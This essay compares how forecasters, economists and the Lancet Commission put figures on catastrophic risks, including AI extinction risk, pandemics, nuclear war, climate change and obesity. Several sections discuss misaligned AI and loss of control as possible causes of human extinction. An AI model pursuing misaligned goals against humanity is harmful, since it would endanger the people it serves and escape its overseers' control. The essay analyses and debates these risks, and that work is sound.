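The most prominent recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger was responding to the resignation of a colleague who feared for human lives. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low, and describes the 10% as the chance without proper safeguards. If the figure does assume no proper safeguards, Hubinger's overall estimate could be lower.

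The median forecast of the tournament's AI experts was a 0.02% chance of extinction by AI by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. If the risk grew evenly between those dates, the forecast for 2036 would be about 0.34%, so Hubinger's figure is some 30 times as high. This can't show that experts in general have become 30 times as worried, because some participants in 2022 may have been as worried as Hubinger without the median reflecting it. Hubinger has probably seen more of the latest systems than almost anyone in the tournament had, but also chose to work on making AI safe, so both explanations of the experts' pessimism apply.

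Gold (2026), a software engineer, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public will mistake such a figure for an expert measurement, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold is right about the record, but the objection applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38%, which looks more precise than Hubinger's "more than 10%" and has no better record. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay by someone who would have liked to adopt a panel's figures, makes a similar objection to all combined forecasts of existential risk, because nobody knows whether people who forecast near events well can also forecast distant ones.

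## Catastrophes ranked by what it is worth paying to avert them

Even if forecasters agreed on the chance of an AI catastrophe, a government would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Economists start from people's willingness to pay for prevention. Measuring lost lives and lost income in money puts them on one scale and lets a government compare the value of averting a catastrophe with the cost. But the method requires a price for a life and an estimate of how much a given sum would reduce the risk, and both are disputed for AI.

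### Pricing lives and consumption

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) measure willingness to pay as the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to be free of a catastrophe. A catastrophe that society would give up 8% to avert ranks above one for which it would give up 5%.

To include deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not the price at which anyone would agree to die. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate such figures by asking people or by observing what they do. US agencies rely mainly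 on the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs.

If every loss is a death and every death has the same price, ranking hazards in money gives the same order as ranking them by expected deaths. Measuring in money adds information when a hazard also destroys wealth, or when the assessor is ranking actions rather than risks. Martin and Pindyck combine deaths and lost income by treating the death of 1% of the population as equivalent to a 5% fall in everyone's consumption.

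### Why one catastrophe's priority depends on the others

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless society averts them, and each would halve future consumption. If only one threatened, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. If both threatened and society could avert only one, it would give up 40% to do so, because a further loss hurts more when people are already poor. But it would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because people who have already sacrificed 40% find further sacrifice harder.

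Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Averting either one alone passes a cost-benefit test, because it is worth 40%. But once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than the cost. Society therefore does best by averting one and accepting the risk of the other. Because the two catastrophes are identical, a government could not arrive at this policy by ranking them by size.

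For a longer list, let w be the willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe and τ (tau) the cost of averting it, both as shares of consumption. Martin and Pindyck convert them into a benefit B and a cost K in terms of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Here η (eta) measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that gives the highest value of

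V = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Benefits add up while costs multiply, so the required ratio of B to K rises with each project society chooses. Another project is worth adding only if its B divided by its K is more than 1 plus the sum of the Bs of the projects already chosen.

One of Martin and Pindyck's examples has three catastrophes and an η of 2. Society would give up 50% of its consumption to avert the first, which would cost 33%. It would give up 37.5% to avert either of the other two, which would cost 20% each. The formula gives these results:

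| Catastrophes averted | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

When η is 2, a V of 1.41 means that society is as well off as if it had averted nothing but could consume 41% more forever. The best plan is to avert the second and third catastrophes, even though people would pay most to avert the first. A government that judged each catastrophe separately would avert all three, because averting each is worth more than it costs. One that started with the best single project and kept adding others while they helped would choose the first and second. Compared with that choice, the best plan cuts the total cost from 47% of consumption to 36%, and this saving is worth more than the protection it gives up.

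The usual cost-benefit test still works for a few small projects, such as building a dam, and for large ones if η is 1. Otherwise a government has to compare every possible set of catastrophes to avert, and with seven catastrophes there are 128 sets.

The method can also value measures that only partly reduce a risk or that reduce several risks at once. If people would give up 50% of consumption to remove a danger and η is 2, they would give up 33% to halve it. A measure that makes several catastrophes less likely can count as a single project, so a government could value a safeguard against pathogens designed with AI without deciding whether they belong under AI or pandemics.

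### Seven catastrophes, but not AI

Martin and Pindyck applied their rule to seven dangers, using figures that they describe as rough:

| Catastrophe | Willingness to pay if η is 2 | Willingness to pay if η is 4 | Cost of averting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 15.9% | 30.9% | 2% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 14.1% | 3% |
| Floods | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Storms | 5.1% | 8.2% | 2% |
| Climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 18.0% | 4% |
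| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 7.9% | 3% |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1% |

Averting any one of the seven catastrophes is worth more than it costs, but society should not avert all of them at either value of η. If η is 2, it should accept the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If η is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Raising η from 2 to 4 moves climate from fifth place to second, even though the facts about the climate are the same, because greater risk aversion gives more weight to rare but severe losses. Martin and Pindyck think policymakers have to choose η themselves, so this ranking depends on a value judgment as much as the EPA's did.

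Some of the inputs are also weak. For the annual chance of nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck averaged one author's estimate of about 7% with others' estimate of 0.5%. They found no estimates of the cost of containing a deadly virus, so the 2% is their own guess.

Martin and Pindyck's seven catastrophes do not include AI. Nor does their list of risks set aside as much less likely, which covers nuclear war, asteroids, gamma-ray bursts and nanotechnology accidents. Human extinction would be hard to add because, when η is above 1, a fall in consumption to zero is infinitely bad, so society would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of it. Economists who want a usable answer for extinction therefore have to price it using the value of a statistical life.

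An extinction risk would also make it less valuable to avert other catastrophes, because there may be nobody left to benefit. A danger that leaves survivors poorer has the opposite effect.

### Jones's estimate for AI

The best-known attempt to price the danger from AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. It begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their activities, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as high, so similar spending might be reasonable.

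Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Another problem is that the 0.3% died despite the response, so the figure doesn't show how much risk the 4% removed. A government needs to know that before copying the policy.

The second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, and it leaves out future generations.

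Jones then adds the effect of spending. In the model, people can spend money for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part and so cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The result varies widely with the inputs:

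| Change to the baseline | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

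More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the sixth row, because less money is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

### Counting ten years of spending

Jones's percentages are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. The supposedly best policy, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person, about a quarter of its cost.

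The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' output but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times too cheap. Correcting this while keeping the other baseline inputs gives much lower budgets:

| Risk from AI over ten years | Best spending per year in Jones's equation | With the units corrected |
|---|---|---|
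| 0.34% | 4% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction, no spending is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 2.4%. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree just as much about the budget. The essay *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* converts the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts into money. It gives the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI as 0.03% by 2050, which would justify no spending in either column. The AI experts' forecasts imply a risk of roughly 0.34% by 2036, the risk in the first row. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would justify spending at least 15.8% of GDP a year, even with the correction.

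Jones's more modest claims are easier to defend. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about $3.1 trillion over ten years. If each of 340 million lives is valued at $10 million, the spending would pay for itself by cutting the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%. With Jones's baseline inputs, the same money would achieve only about a third of that reduction. But those inputs are guesses, and the first projects in a neglected field may well be three times as effective as the inputs imply.

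### Prices taken from small risks

Critics object that nobody has measured what people would pay to prevent extinction. Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from risks of around 1 in 10,000 to a few people at a time. At $10 million each, all American lives together would be worth $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of US output, which nobody could pay. The forum post *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric* argues that governments use the figure only in specific circumstances, and inconsistently.

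Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, accept that the figure describes small changes in risk and may not give a sensible total when added up across a whole country. They use it anyway because even a severe pandemic gives each individual only a small chance of dying. They find that society would give up more than 10% of its consumption to avert future pandemics. Their defense also works fairly well for a 1% risk from AI, which most people could in principle pay to remove over a decade or two. It is much weaker for a 10% risk, because removing that risk would be worth $1 million per person, more than 11 years of GDP per head.

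Shulman and Thornley reply by testing a different value for a year of healthy life. Health economists often use $50,000, a figure that dates from the 1990s and comes to more than $100,000 when updated for inflation and growth. At $100,000, reducing the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in ten years' time would be worth about $412 billion to Americans. This is slightly more than the $400 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for their proposed measures, so the case narrowly holds. At $50,000 it would fail, unless the measures reduced the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

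In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that people value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. As a check, Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on planetary defense and reduced the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points. That comes to about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses as the value of a life ten years from now.

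This could mean that Americans care less about extinction than economists assume, or that the government spends too little. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of adults thought asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority. The estimate also depends on whether the government could have bought more safety at the same price. If the next step would have cost far more, stopping at $3 billion is weak evidence of what a life is worth to Americans.

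Chevalier also points out that other countries benefit from American safety spending whether or not they pay for it. This gives each government a reason to wait for the others. Shulman and Thornley see the same fact as a reason to share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their conservative test for the United States alone, but it could pass for a group of countries.

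Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, defended cost-benefit analysis more generally in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He agreed that economists' tools suit small changes better than catastrophes, but argued that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would mean losing "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss".

### Rich and poor lives

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Chevalier notes that Europe's GDP per head is about half that of the United States, and that estimates of the value of a statistical life there are also about half as large. If an American life counts as $10 million and a European life as $5 million, a disaster that kills 1,000 Americans ranks above one that kills 1,500 Europeans. Deaths in poorer countries would count for far less. Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem only by assuming that everyone is identical.

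Within a country, governments usually avoid valuing richer people's lives more highly by using one figure for everyone. Between countries, economists can give more weight to money that belongs to poorer people, as Shrader-Frechette suggested for risk-cost-benefit analysis. If η is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much, so the European and the American life count equally. If η is 2, the dollar is worth four times as much and the European life counts double. An assessor who wants every life to count equally could use one price worldwide, or count avoidable years of healthy life instead of money.

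The choice matters a great deal when comparing AI with floods or epidemics that mostly kill people in poor countries. It matters less when comparing two causes of extinction, since either would kill rich and poor alike.

### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured how much any sum of money reduces the risk from AI. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion easy to justify but left open which measures would work, listing slower development, safety research and a focus on narrow AI as possibilities. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans thinks the only known method is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable.

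Gans is too quick to dismiss research, but if slowing down is the main remedy, people would have to give up whatever AI would have brought them in the meantime, which is very different from funding a research program. Jones's slides describe an earlier model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People with an η of 1 would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for that growth, while those with an η of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, even people with an η of 3 would accept about 25%. The losses from delay are therefore at least as uncertain as its benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that in some cases people would prefer not to develop AI at all.

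Shulman and Thornley deal with the uncertainty by asking how little the spending would have to achieve to be worthwhile. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they claim would together reduce the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Using the lowest official value for a life and a high discount rate, the benefit to Americans is $646 billion, and the measures would cost less than $400 billion.

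Shulman and Thornley test the measures as a package, and about 94% of the itemized costs are for pandemics. The package could therefore pass even if the AI measures achieved nothing. Martin and Pindyck's rule would require a separate estimate for each part, although at this scale the parts hardly affect one another. The AI measures would cost up to $10 billion. At Shulman and Thornley's prices, they would pay for themselves if they had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

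## The Lancet Commission's ranking of 17 threats in healthy life years

Shulman and Thornley asked what reducing the risk of catastrophe would be worth in dollars. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of several dozen experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet, measured threats in healthy years of life instead. Its report, launched at the World Health Summit in Berlin on 11 October 2026, is the most direct recent attempt to put AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change on one cardinal scale. The scale also includes obesity, smoking and poor schooling.

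Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, chaired the commission with Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. When Murray introduced the project in IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), he expected results by the end of 2024. He mentioned pandemics, climate change, conflict, aging populations, obesity and antimicrobial resistance, but not AI. Down To Earth's *Lancet Commission will look at factors that will impact population health* adds food insecurity and "fraying multilateralism", neither of which has its own entry in the final list. In Stanford Medicine's interview *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray recalled that AI had been on the commissioners' list from their first discussions and that there had been "a lot of giggling" about it.

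### Best and worst futures

The commission defined a threat as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. It chose 17 from hundreds of candidates. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, it compared them by "cumulative expected amenable" disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) from 2025 to 2100. For each threat, the analysts described a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, and estimated the DALYs in each. The difference is the amenable loss, the part that people could avoid.

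Suppose a hypothetical disease will cause the loss of 5 billion DALYs if current trends continue, 3 billion in the best future and 8 billion in the worst. Its amenable loss is the difference between the worst and best futures, or 5 billion DALYs. Only 2 billion of that comes from improving on current trends. The other 3 billion comes from preventing the disease from becoming worse than current trends imply. Treating the amenable loss as the gain from new policies therefore overstates what they can achieve.

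The size of the gap also depends on which futures the analysts consider plausible. For climate change, they compared warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C and found a difference of 1.89 billion DALYs, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). United Nations estimates, reproduced by RAND in 2024, put the chance of warming above 4°C this century at only about 1%. With a milder worst case, the climate figure would be smaller.

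Europa Press reports that the commission considered both impact and probability for AI and nuclear war, but doesn't mention weighting by probability for climate change. If the commission compared two climate futures without asking how likely they are, the figures are not strictly comparable. Without such weighting, the gap between a future in which AI kills everyone and one in which it does no harm would be hundreds of billions of DALYs, far more than for any other threat. The World Health Summit applies the word "expected" to all the threats, so the analysts may have allowed for probability in the other cases too, but the published summaries do not show how.

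A threat had to reach 1 billion DALYs to count as a major catastrophe, about twice the 500 million caused by Covid-19. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Kanem as saying that the major threats would each reach 1 billion "in the reference scenario", which is the forecast if current trends continue, but *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes the threshold as 1 billion *avoidable* DALYs. A disease that will cause 1.5 billion DALYs, of which policy could avoid only 200 million, would count as a major catastrophe only under the first definition.

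The threshold also affects what people call a catastrophe. In his interview with Stanford, Murray described climate change as "a serious risk, but it's not a catastrophic risk of the century". He was reassuring young people who feared the world would become too hot to live in. But the commission's report puts climate change among its major catastrophic threats. Both descriptions are defensible, since 1.89 billion DALYs is nearly four times the toll of Covid-19 but far short of extinction.

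### The pyramid and the totals

The commission arranged its results as a pyramid. At the top are two threats with the potential to cause human extinction by 2100, although it considers this unlikely for both. Below them are 15 major catastrophic threats, and the base contains the many other risks that affect health. News reports give these totals:

| Threat | Level of the pyramid | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
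|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | Extinction potential | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict and the famine after it | Extinction potential | 9.35 billion |
| Obesity | Major catastrophic threat | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | Major catastrophic threat | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | Major catastrophic threat | 13.8 billion |
| Climate change | Major catastrophic threat | 1.89 billion |

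The other major threats are naturally occurring pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, air pollution, childhood malnutrition, conventional war, the collapse of international health aid, alcohol, smoking, high blood pressure, poor mental health and unhealthy aging.

AI is at the top of the pyramid but ranks no higher than fourth by total DALYs, because obesity, education and inequality all have larger totals. The commission evidently thought the possibility of extinction deserved more attention than its expected toll alone would justify. It did not quantify this extra importance, so nobody can tell how much larger obesity's total would have to be to outrank a small chance of extinction.

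The totals combine the probability of a disaster with the harm it would do, and they may include disasters that most people would survive, so AI's higher total does not show that it is more likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity. The ranking is easy to misread this way, as in the title of 凤凰网's Chinese commentary *《柳叶刀》警告：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), which means "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity". AI's total is also only 11% higher than that of nuclear war, and forecasters disagree about AI by much more than that.

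The way threats are grouped affects the ranking, as it did when the states ranked environmental problems. Dockrill explains that the obesity entry includes the health effects of poor diet and too little exercise as well as high body weight. If the commission had listed the three separately, low educational attainment might have come first. The commission avoided double counting between AI and pandemics by restricting the pandemic entry to natural outbreaks and putting weapons made with AI's help under AI. But a pathogen that terrorists engineer without AI, or one that escapes from a laboratory, does not seem to belong under either heading.

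The commission estimated each threat separately, so the totals cannot be added together. For example, a woman who left school early, has always been poor, is obese and has high blood pressure might lose 20 years of life to a stroke. Analysts could reasonably attribute those 20 years to any of the four threats, so adding the four totals would count them as 80. For the same reason, dividing obesity's 23.1 billion by the 246 billion DALYs that the commission expects from all disease and injury up to 2100 would give a misleading figure for obesity's share.

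### A rough sum for extinction by AI

Because there is no base rate for extinction, the commission relied on expert opinion and on superforecasters. It reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. Anderson traces these figures to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which the commission's report does not name.

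The accounts of the launch do not explain how the commission got from such probabilities to 10.4 billion DALYs. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not the commission's own method, gives a sense of the size. There are about 8.2 billion people. If each has 40 healthy years left on average, the death of everyone would cost 328 billion DALYs. Multiplying by the two probabilities gives:

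8.2 billion × 40 × 0.4% ≈ 1.3 billion DALYs

8.2 billion × 40 × 3% ≈ 9.8 billion DALYs

The second result is close to the commission's figure, so the commission may have used the specialists' forecast. The match could also be a coincidence, because it depends on assuming that people have 40 healthy years left. With 50 years, the forecast gives 12.3 billion. The commission's figures for nuclear war, 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, come to about 70 DALYs per death, perhaps because famine kills so many young children or because survivors would also be ill. At that rate, 10.4 billion DALYs from AI would mean about 148 million expected deaths, or 1.8% of the people now alive.

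Murray told Stanford Medicine that it probably doesn't matter whether the risk of extinction is 1%, 5% or 10%, because all three call for serious attention. All three do justify concern, but they give AI very different ranks on his commission's scale. By the same rough calculation, a 1% risk amounts to 3.3 billion DALYs, well below income inequality. A 5% risk amounts to 16.4 billion, slightly more than low educational attainment, and AI overtakes obesity at about 7%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would put AI first by a wide margin.

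The calculation also shows why the commission could leave out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which it judged too unlikely to matter before 2100. A threat that either kills everyone or does no harm needs a probability of about 0.3% to reach 1 billion expected DALYs. Toby Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes, 1 in 10,000 per century, gives 33 million. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is just above the 0.3% threshold.

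The commission omitted mirror life, the category that includes mirror bacteria, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. After one of Murray's talks, an audience member told him he should have included it. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built an AI system that could kill everyone either. The practical difference may be that forecasters had already supplied numbers for AI, which is a weak reason to think mirror life is less dangerous.

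### Dates, births and remedies

Even people who accept a 3% risk can get very different totals, because they have to decide which lost years to count. These figures assume a constant population of 8.2 billion and, except where the table gives 40 healthy years per person, treat every year of life as healthy:

| What the assessor counts | At 0.4% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, with 40 healthy years left each | 1.3 billion | 9.8 billion |
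| The same, if policy can remove only half of the risk | 0.7 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Extinction in 2090, counting only years before 2100 | 0.3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Extinction now, counting everyone who would have lived in the next 75 years | 2.5 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Extinction now, counting everyone who would have lived in the next 1,000 years | 33 billion | 246 billion |

Obesity's 23.1 billion is larger than every figure in the first four rows and smaller than both in the last.

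Health researchers normally count all the years of life lost to a death toward the year in which it happens. On that convention, extinction in 2090 would count about as much as extinction tomorrow, apart from changes in population. If an assessor instead counts only the years lost before the end of 2099, an extinction late in the century would count for very little. The choice of convention matters particularly for AI because forecasters disagree so much about when a dangerous system might exist.

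The 2100 cutoff is hard to justify for threats whose effects last longer. Murray recalled that some commissioners doubted they could look that far ahead, and that climate specialists persuaded them by pointing out that carbon released now will have effects for two or three centuries. By the same reasoning, the commission should have counted some of the harm after 2100.

Counting future generations for AI but only 75 years of obesity is unfair, and it produces AI's overwhelming lead in the last row. Obesity's avoidable toll averages about 308 million DALYs a year. Over 1,000 years at that rate, it would reach 308 billion, more than AI's 246 billion at a 3% risk. The case for putting extinction first therefore also assumes that people will eventually bring obesity under control, while nobody can reverse an extinction. This is quite likely to be true. Murray expects the new weight-loss drugs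 to slow the obesity epidemic.

DALYs are also an odd measure of harm to people who might never be born. Girls who stay in school longer tend to have fewer children, and Dockrill reports that slower population growth is part of the reason more education would reduce the burden of disease. A child who is never born can't become ill, so part of the 16.1 billion may reflect smaller future populations as well as healthier people. The commission surely doesn't regard the absence of people as a benefit in itself, but the same arithmetic applied to extinction would subtract all the future illness it prevents. If everyone died now, their deaths would add 328 billion DALYs but prevent nearly all of the 246 billion that the commission expects from ordinary disease and injury, for a net loss of only about 82 billion. Supporters of future generations would say that the absence of future people should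 add to the loss rather than reduce it, since people who live mostly healthy lives gain far more than illness takes from them.

The second row matters because the commission ranked avoidable harm. A 3% chance of extinction produces 9.8 billion amenable DALYs only if the risk is 3% in the worst future and zero in the best. If the best available policies would still leave a 1.5% risk, the total falls by half. The threat would then rank lower because people could do less about it, even though the risk would be no smaller. Ranking by avoidable harm is a sensible way to decide where to spend money but a poor way to compare how dangerous threats are.

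### Where misalignment went

The tournament's forecasts covered extinction by AI from any cause. The entry at the top of the pyramid is narrower. Dockrill quotes the commission's wording as "malicious AI, including using AI to create new bioweapons". Misalignment would not fit this description, because no person would be using the system to do harm.

Accounts differ on whether the entry covers anything besides weapons. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026), a bdnews24 article that draws on The Guardian, describes the danger as "AI-enabled biological weapons". 凤凰网 says these weapons are the only route to extinction that the commission considered. The word "including" suggests a wider category, but none of these accounts mentions misalignment as part of it.

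If the entry is mostly about biological weapons, the tournament had a more relevant question, on extinction caused by engineered pathogens. That question covered pathogens made with or without AI. The same illustrative 328 billion DALYs give these results:

| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI, from any cause | 0.4%, or 1.3 billion DALYs | 3%, or 9.8 billion DALYs |
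| Extinction by engineered pathogens | 0.01%, or 0.03 billion DALYs | 1%, or 3.3 billion DALYs |

Counting attacks that leave survivors would raise the pathogen specialists' total. The specialists gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, including the 1% for extinction. If each of the smaller catastrophes killed exactly a tenth, the total would be 3.9 billion DALYs, well under half of the commission's 10.4 billion.

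This comparison calls for caution because only seven pathogen specialists answered, in 2022, when AI systems were much less capable in biology. The commission could have had good grounds for a higher estimate. 凤凰网 describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which people used its model Claude for work that might support the development of biological weapons. Several involved research proposals about making viruses more dangerous. The cases show that people ask for such help, but not that anyone could have built a weapon with it, and some of the users may have been doing ordinary research. Turning this evidence into a probability would require a new forecast about malicious use specifically, rather than one about every kind of AI disaster.

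If the commission did use the 3%, it probably included some risk from misalignment in a total it labeled malicious use. Officials would then overestimate what they could achieve with measures against terrorists. Murray's suggestions for biological weapons include regulating more closely who can buy nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, and monitoring other purchases. Such controls might stop a terrorist, and conceivably an AI system that needed the same materials, but they would do nothing about misalignment itself. If the commission instead removed misalignment from its estimate, its total does not count that danger.

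If half of the specialists' 3% came from malicious use and half from misalignment, each would account for about 4.9 billion DALYs in the rough calculation, more than twice the commission's figure for climate change. With the superforecasters' 0.4%, each would account for about 0.7 billion and fall below the threshold for a major threat, although together they would pass it. The even split is only an example, because nobody in the tournament forecast the actual split.

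Murray knew about the danger from AI. In the Stanford interview, he distinguished biological weapons from loss of control and from the manipulation of systems such as hospitals. He called alignment "really hard". He said the companies were trying, but that they argued competition with China meant nobody would slow down.

His remarks suggest why the commission may have omitted misalignment, though he did not offer them as an explanation. The commission looked for threats that policy could reduce, and practical measures against biological weapons are easier to list than measures against misalignment. A danger with no agreed remedy has few amenable DALYs, however many people it might kill. If this is why misalignment is missing, its absence does not show that the commission considered it unlikely.

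That judgment would also be debatable, because a government can restrict the development of a technology before anyone knows how to make it safe. According to 凤凰网, rival AI executives Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported slowing AI development in September 2026. Their support suggests that policy could reduce at least some of the risk, though it does not prove that a slowdown would happen.

The commission's recommendations fit the threat it named. It wants governments to build health systems that are ready for emergencies, invest much more in innovation, and track new threats. Better hospitals and faster vaccines would save many lives after an attack with a pathogen. Like the all-purpose precautions RAND recommended, they would do much less against a misaligned AI system.

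### The case for an inclusive list

Kanem said at the launch that the commission's definition of a threat was "deliberately inclusive", which is why obesity and poor schooling "sit squarely and surprisingly on the same list as nuclear war". Ibrahim Abubakar, another commissioner, said the aim was to help policymakers understand the risks and how to reduce them.

This helps guard a health minister against preparing for the last pandemic while neglecting slower losses that add up to far more. Counting avoidable harm also partly addresses critics' complaint about the EPA, that a list of problems by size does not show what to do. But it leaves out the cost of avoiding the harm, so obesity's larger total does not show that money would do more good spent on obesity than on AI.

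An inclusive list also mixes different kinds of things. Income inequality is a social condition, high blood pressure is a risk factor for disease, and a nuclear war is an event. This mixture is one reason the commission's totals overlap, and the EPA's outside scientists criticized the 1987 list for a similar one. The commission could reply that governments have programs for all of these and must choose between them anyway.

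The different standards of evidence are harder to defend. The climate figure covers only direct harms that researchers can measure today, such as deaths from heat and air pollution. It leaves out displacement, drought and effects on mental health, and the commission acknowledges that the real burden is probably higher. For AI, the commission had to rely on opinions about an event that has never happened. Applying the stricter standard to AI would have shrunk or removed its entry, while applying the looser one to climate change would have raised the climate figure above 1.89 billion. The ratio between the two totals therefore partly reflects how much speculation the commission allowed in each case.

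Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to any numerical estimate of extinction risk. 凤凰网 quotes her as saying that figures such as 10% or 20% are unscientific because they can be neither falsified nor verified. She was responding to the argument over Hubinger's estimate, but her objection applies equally to the commission's 0.4% and 3%. Until 2030, it also applies to the 0% chance that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave of AI destroying the world by then.

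Nobody can check a forecast of obesity in 2100 yet either, but researchers can measure how many people are obese now, how quickly that number is rising, and how much more often obese people die of heart disease. If the forecast is wrong, researchers will notice within a decade or two and can correct it. No comparable measurements support an estimate of extinction by AI, so Khlaaf's criticism justifies showing the AI total as a wide range, but not as zero.

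Regular updates would help with this. The commission has proposed a permanent monitor of the threats, and CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast from a Washington think tank, describes a plan for yearly reviews. Updates matter most for the AI entry, because the borrowed forecasts were already four years old at the launch. In the rough calculation, each percentage point added to the forecast risk of extinction adds 3.3 billion DALYs, more than the commission's total for climate change.
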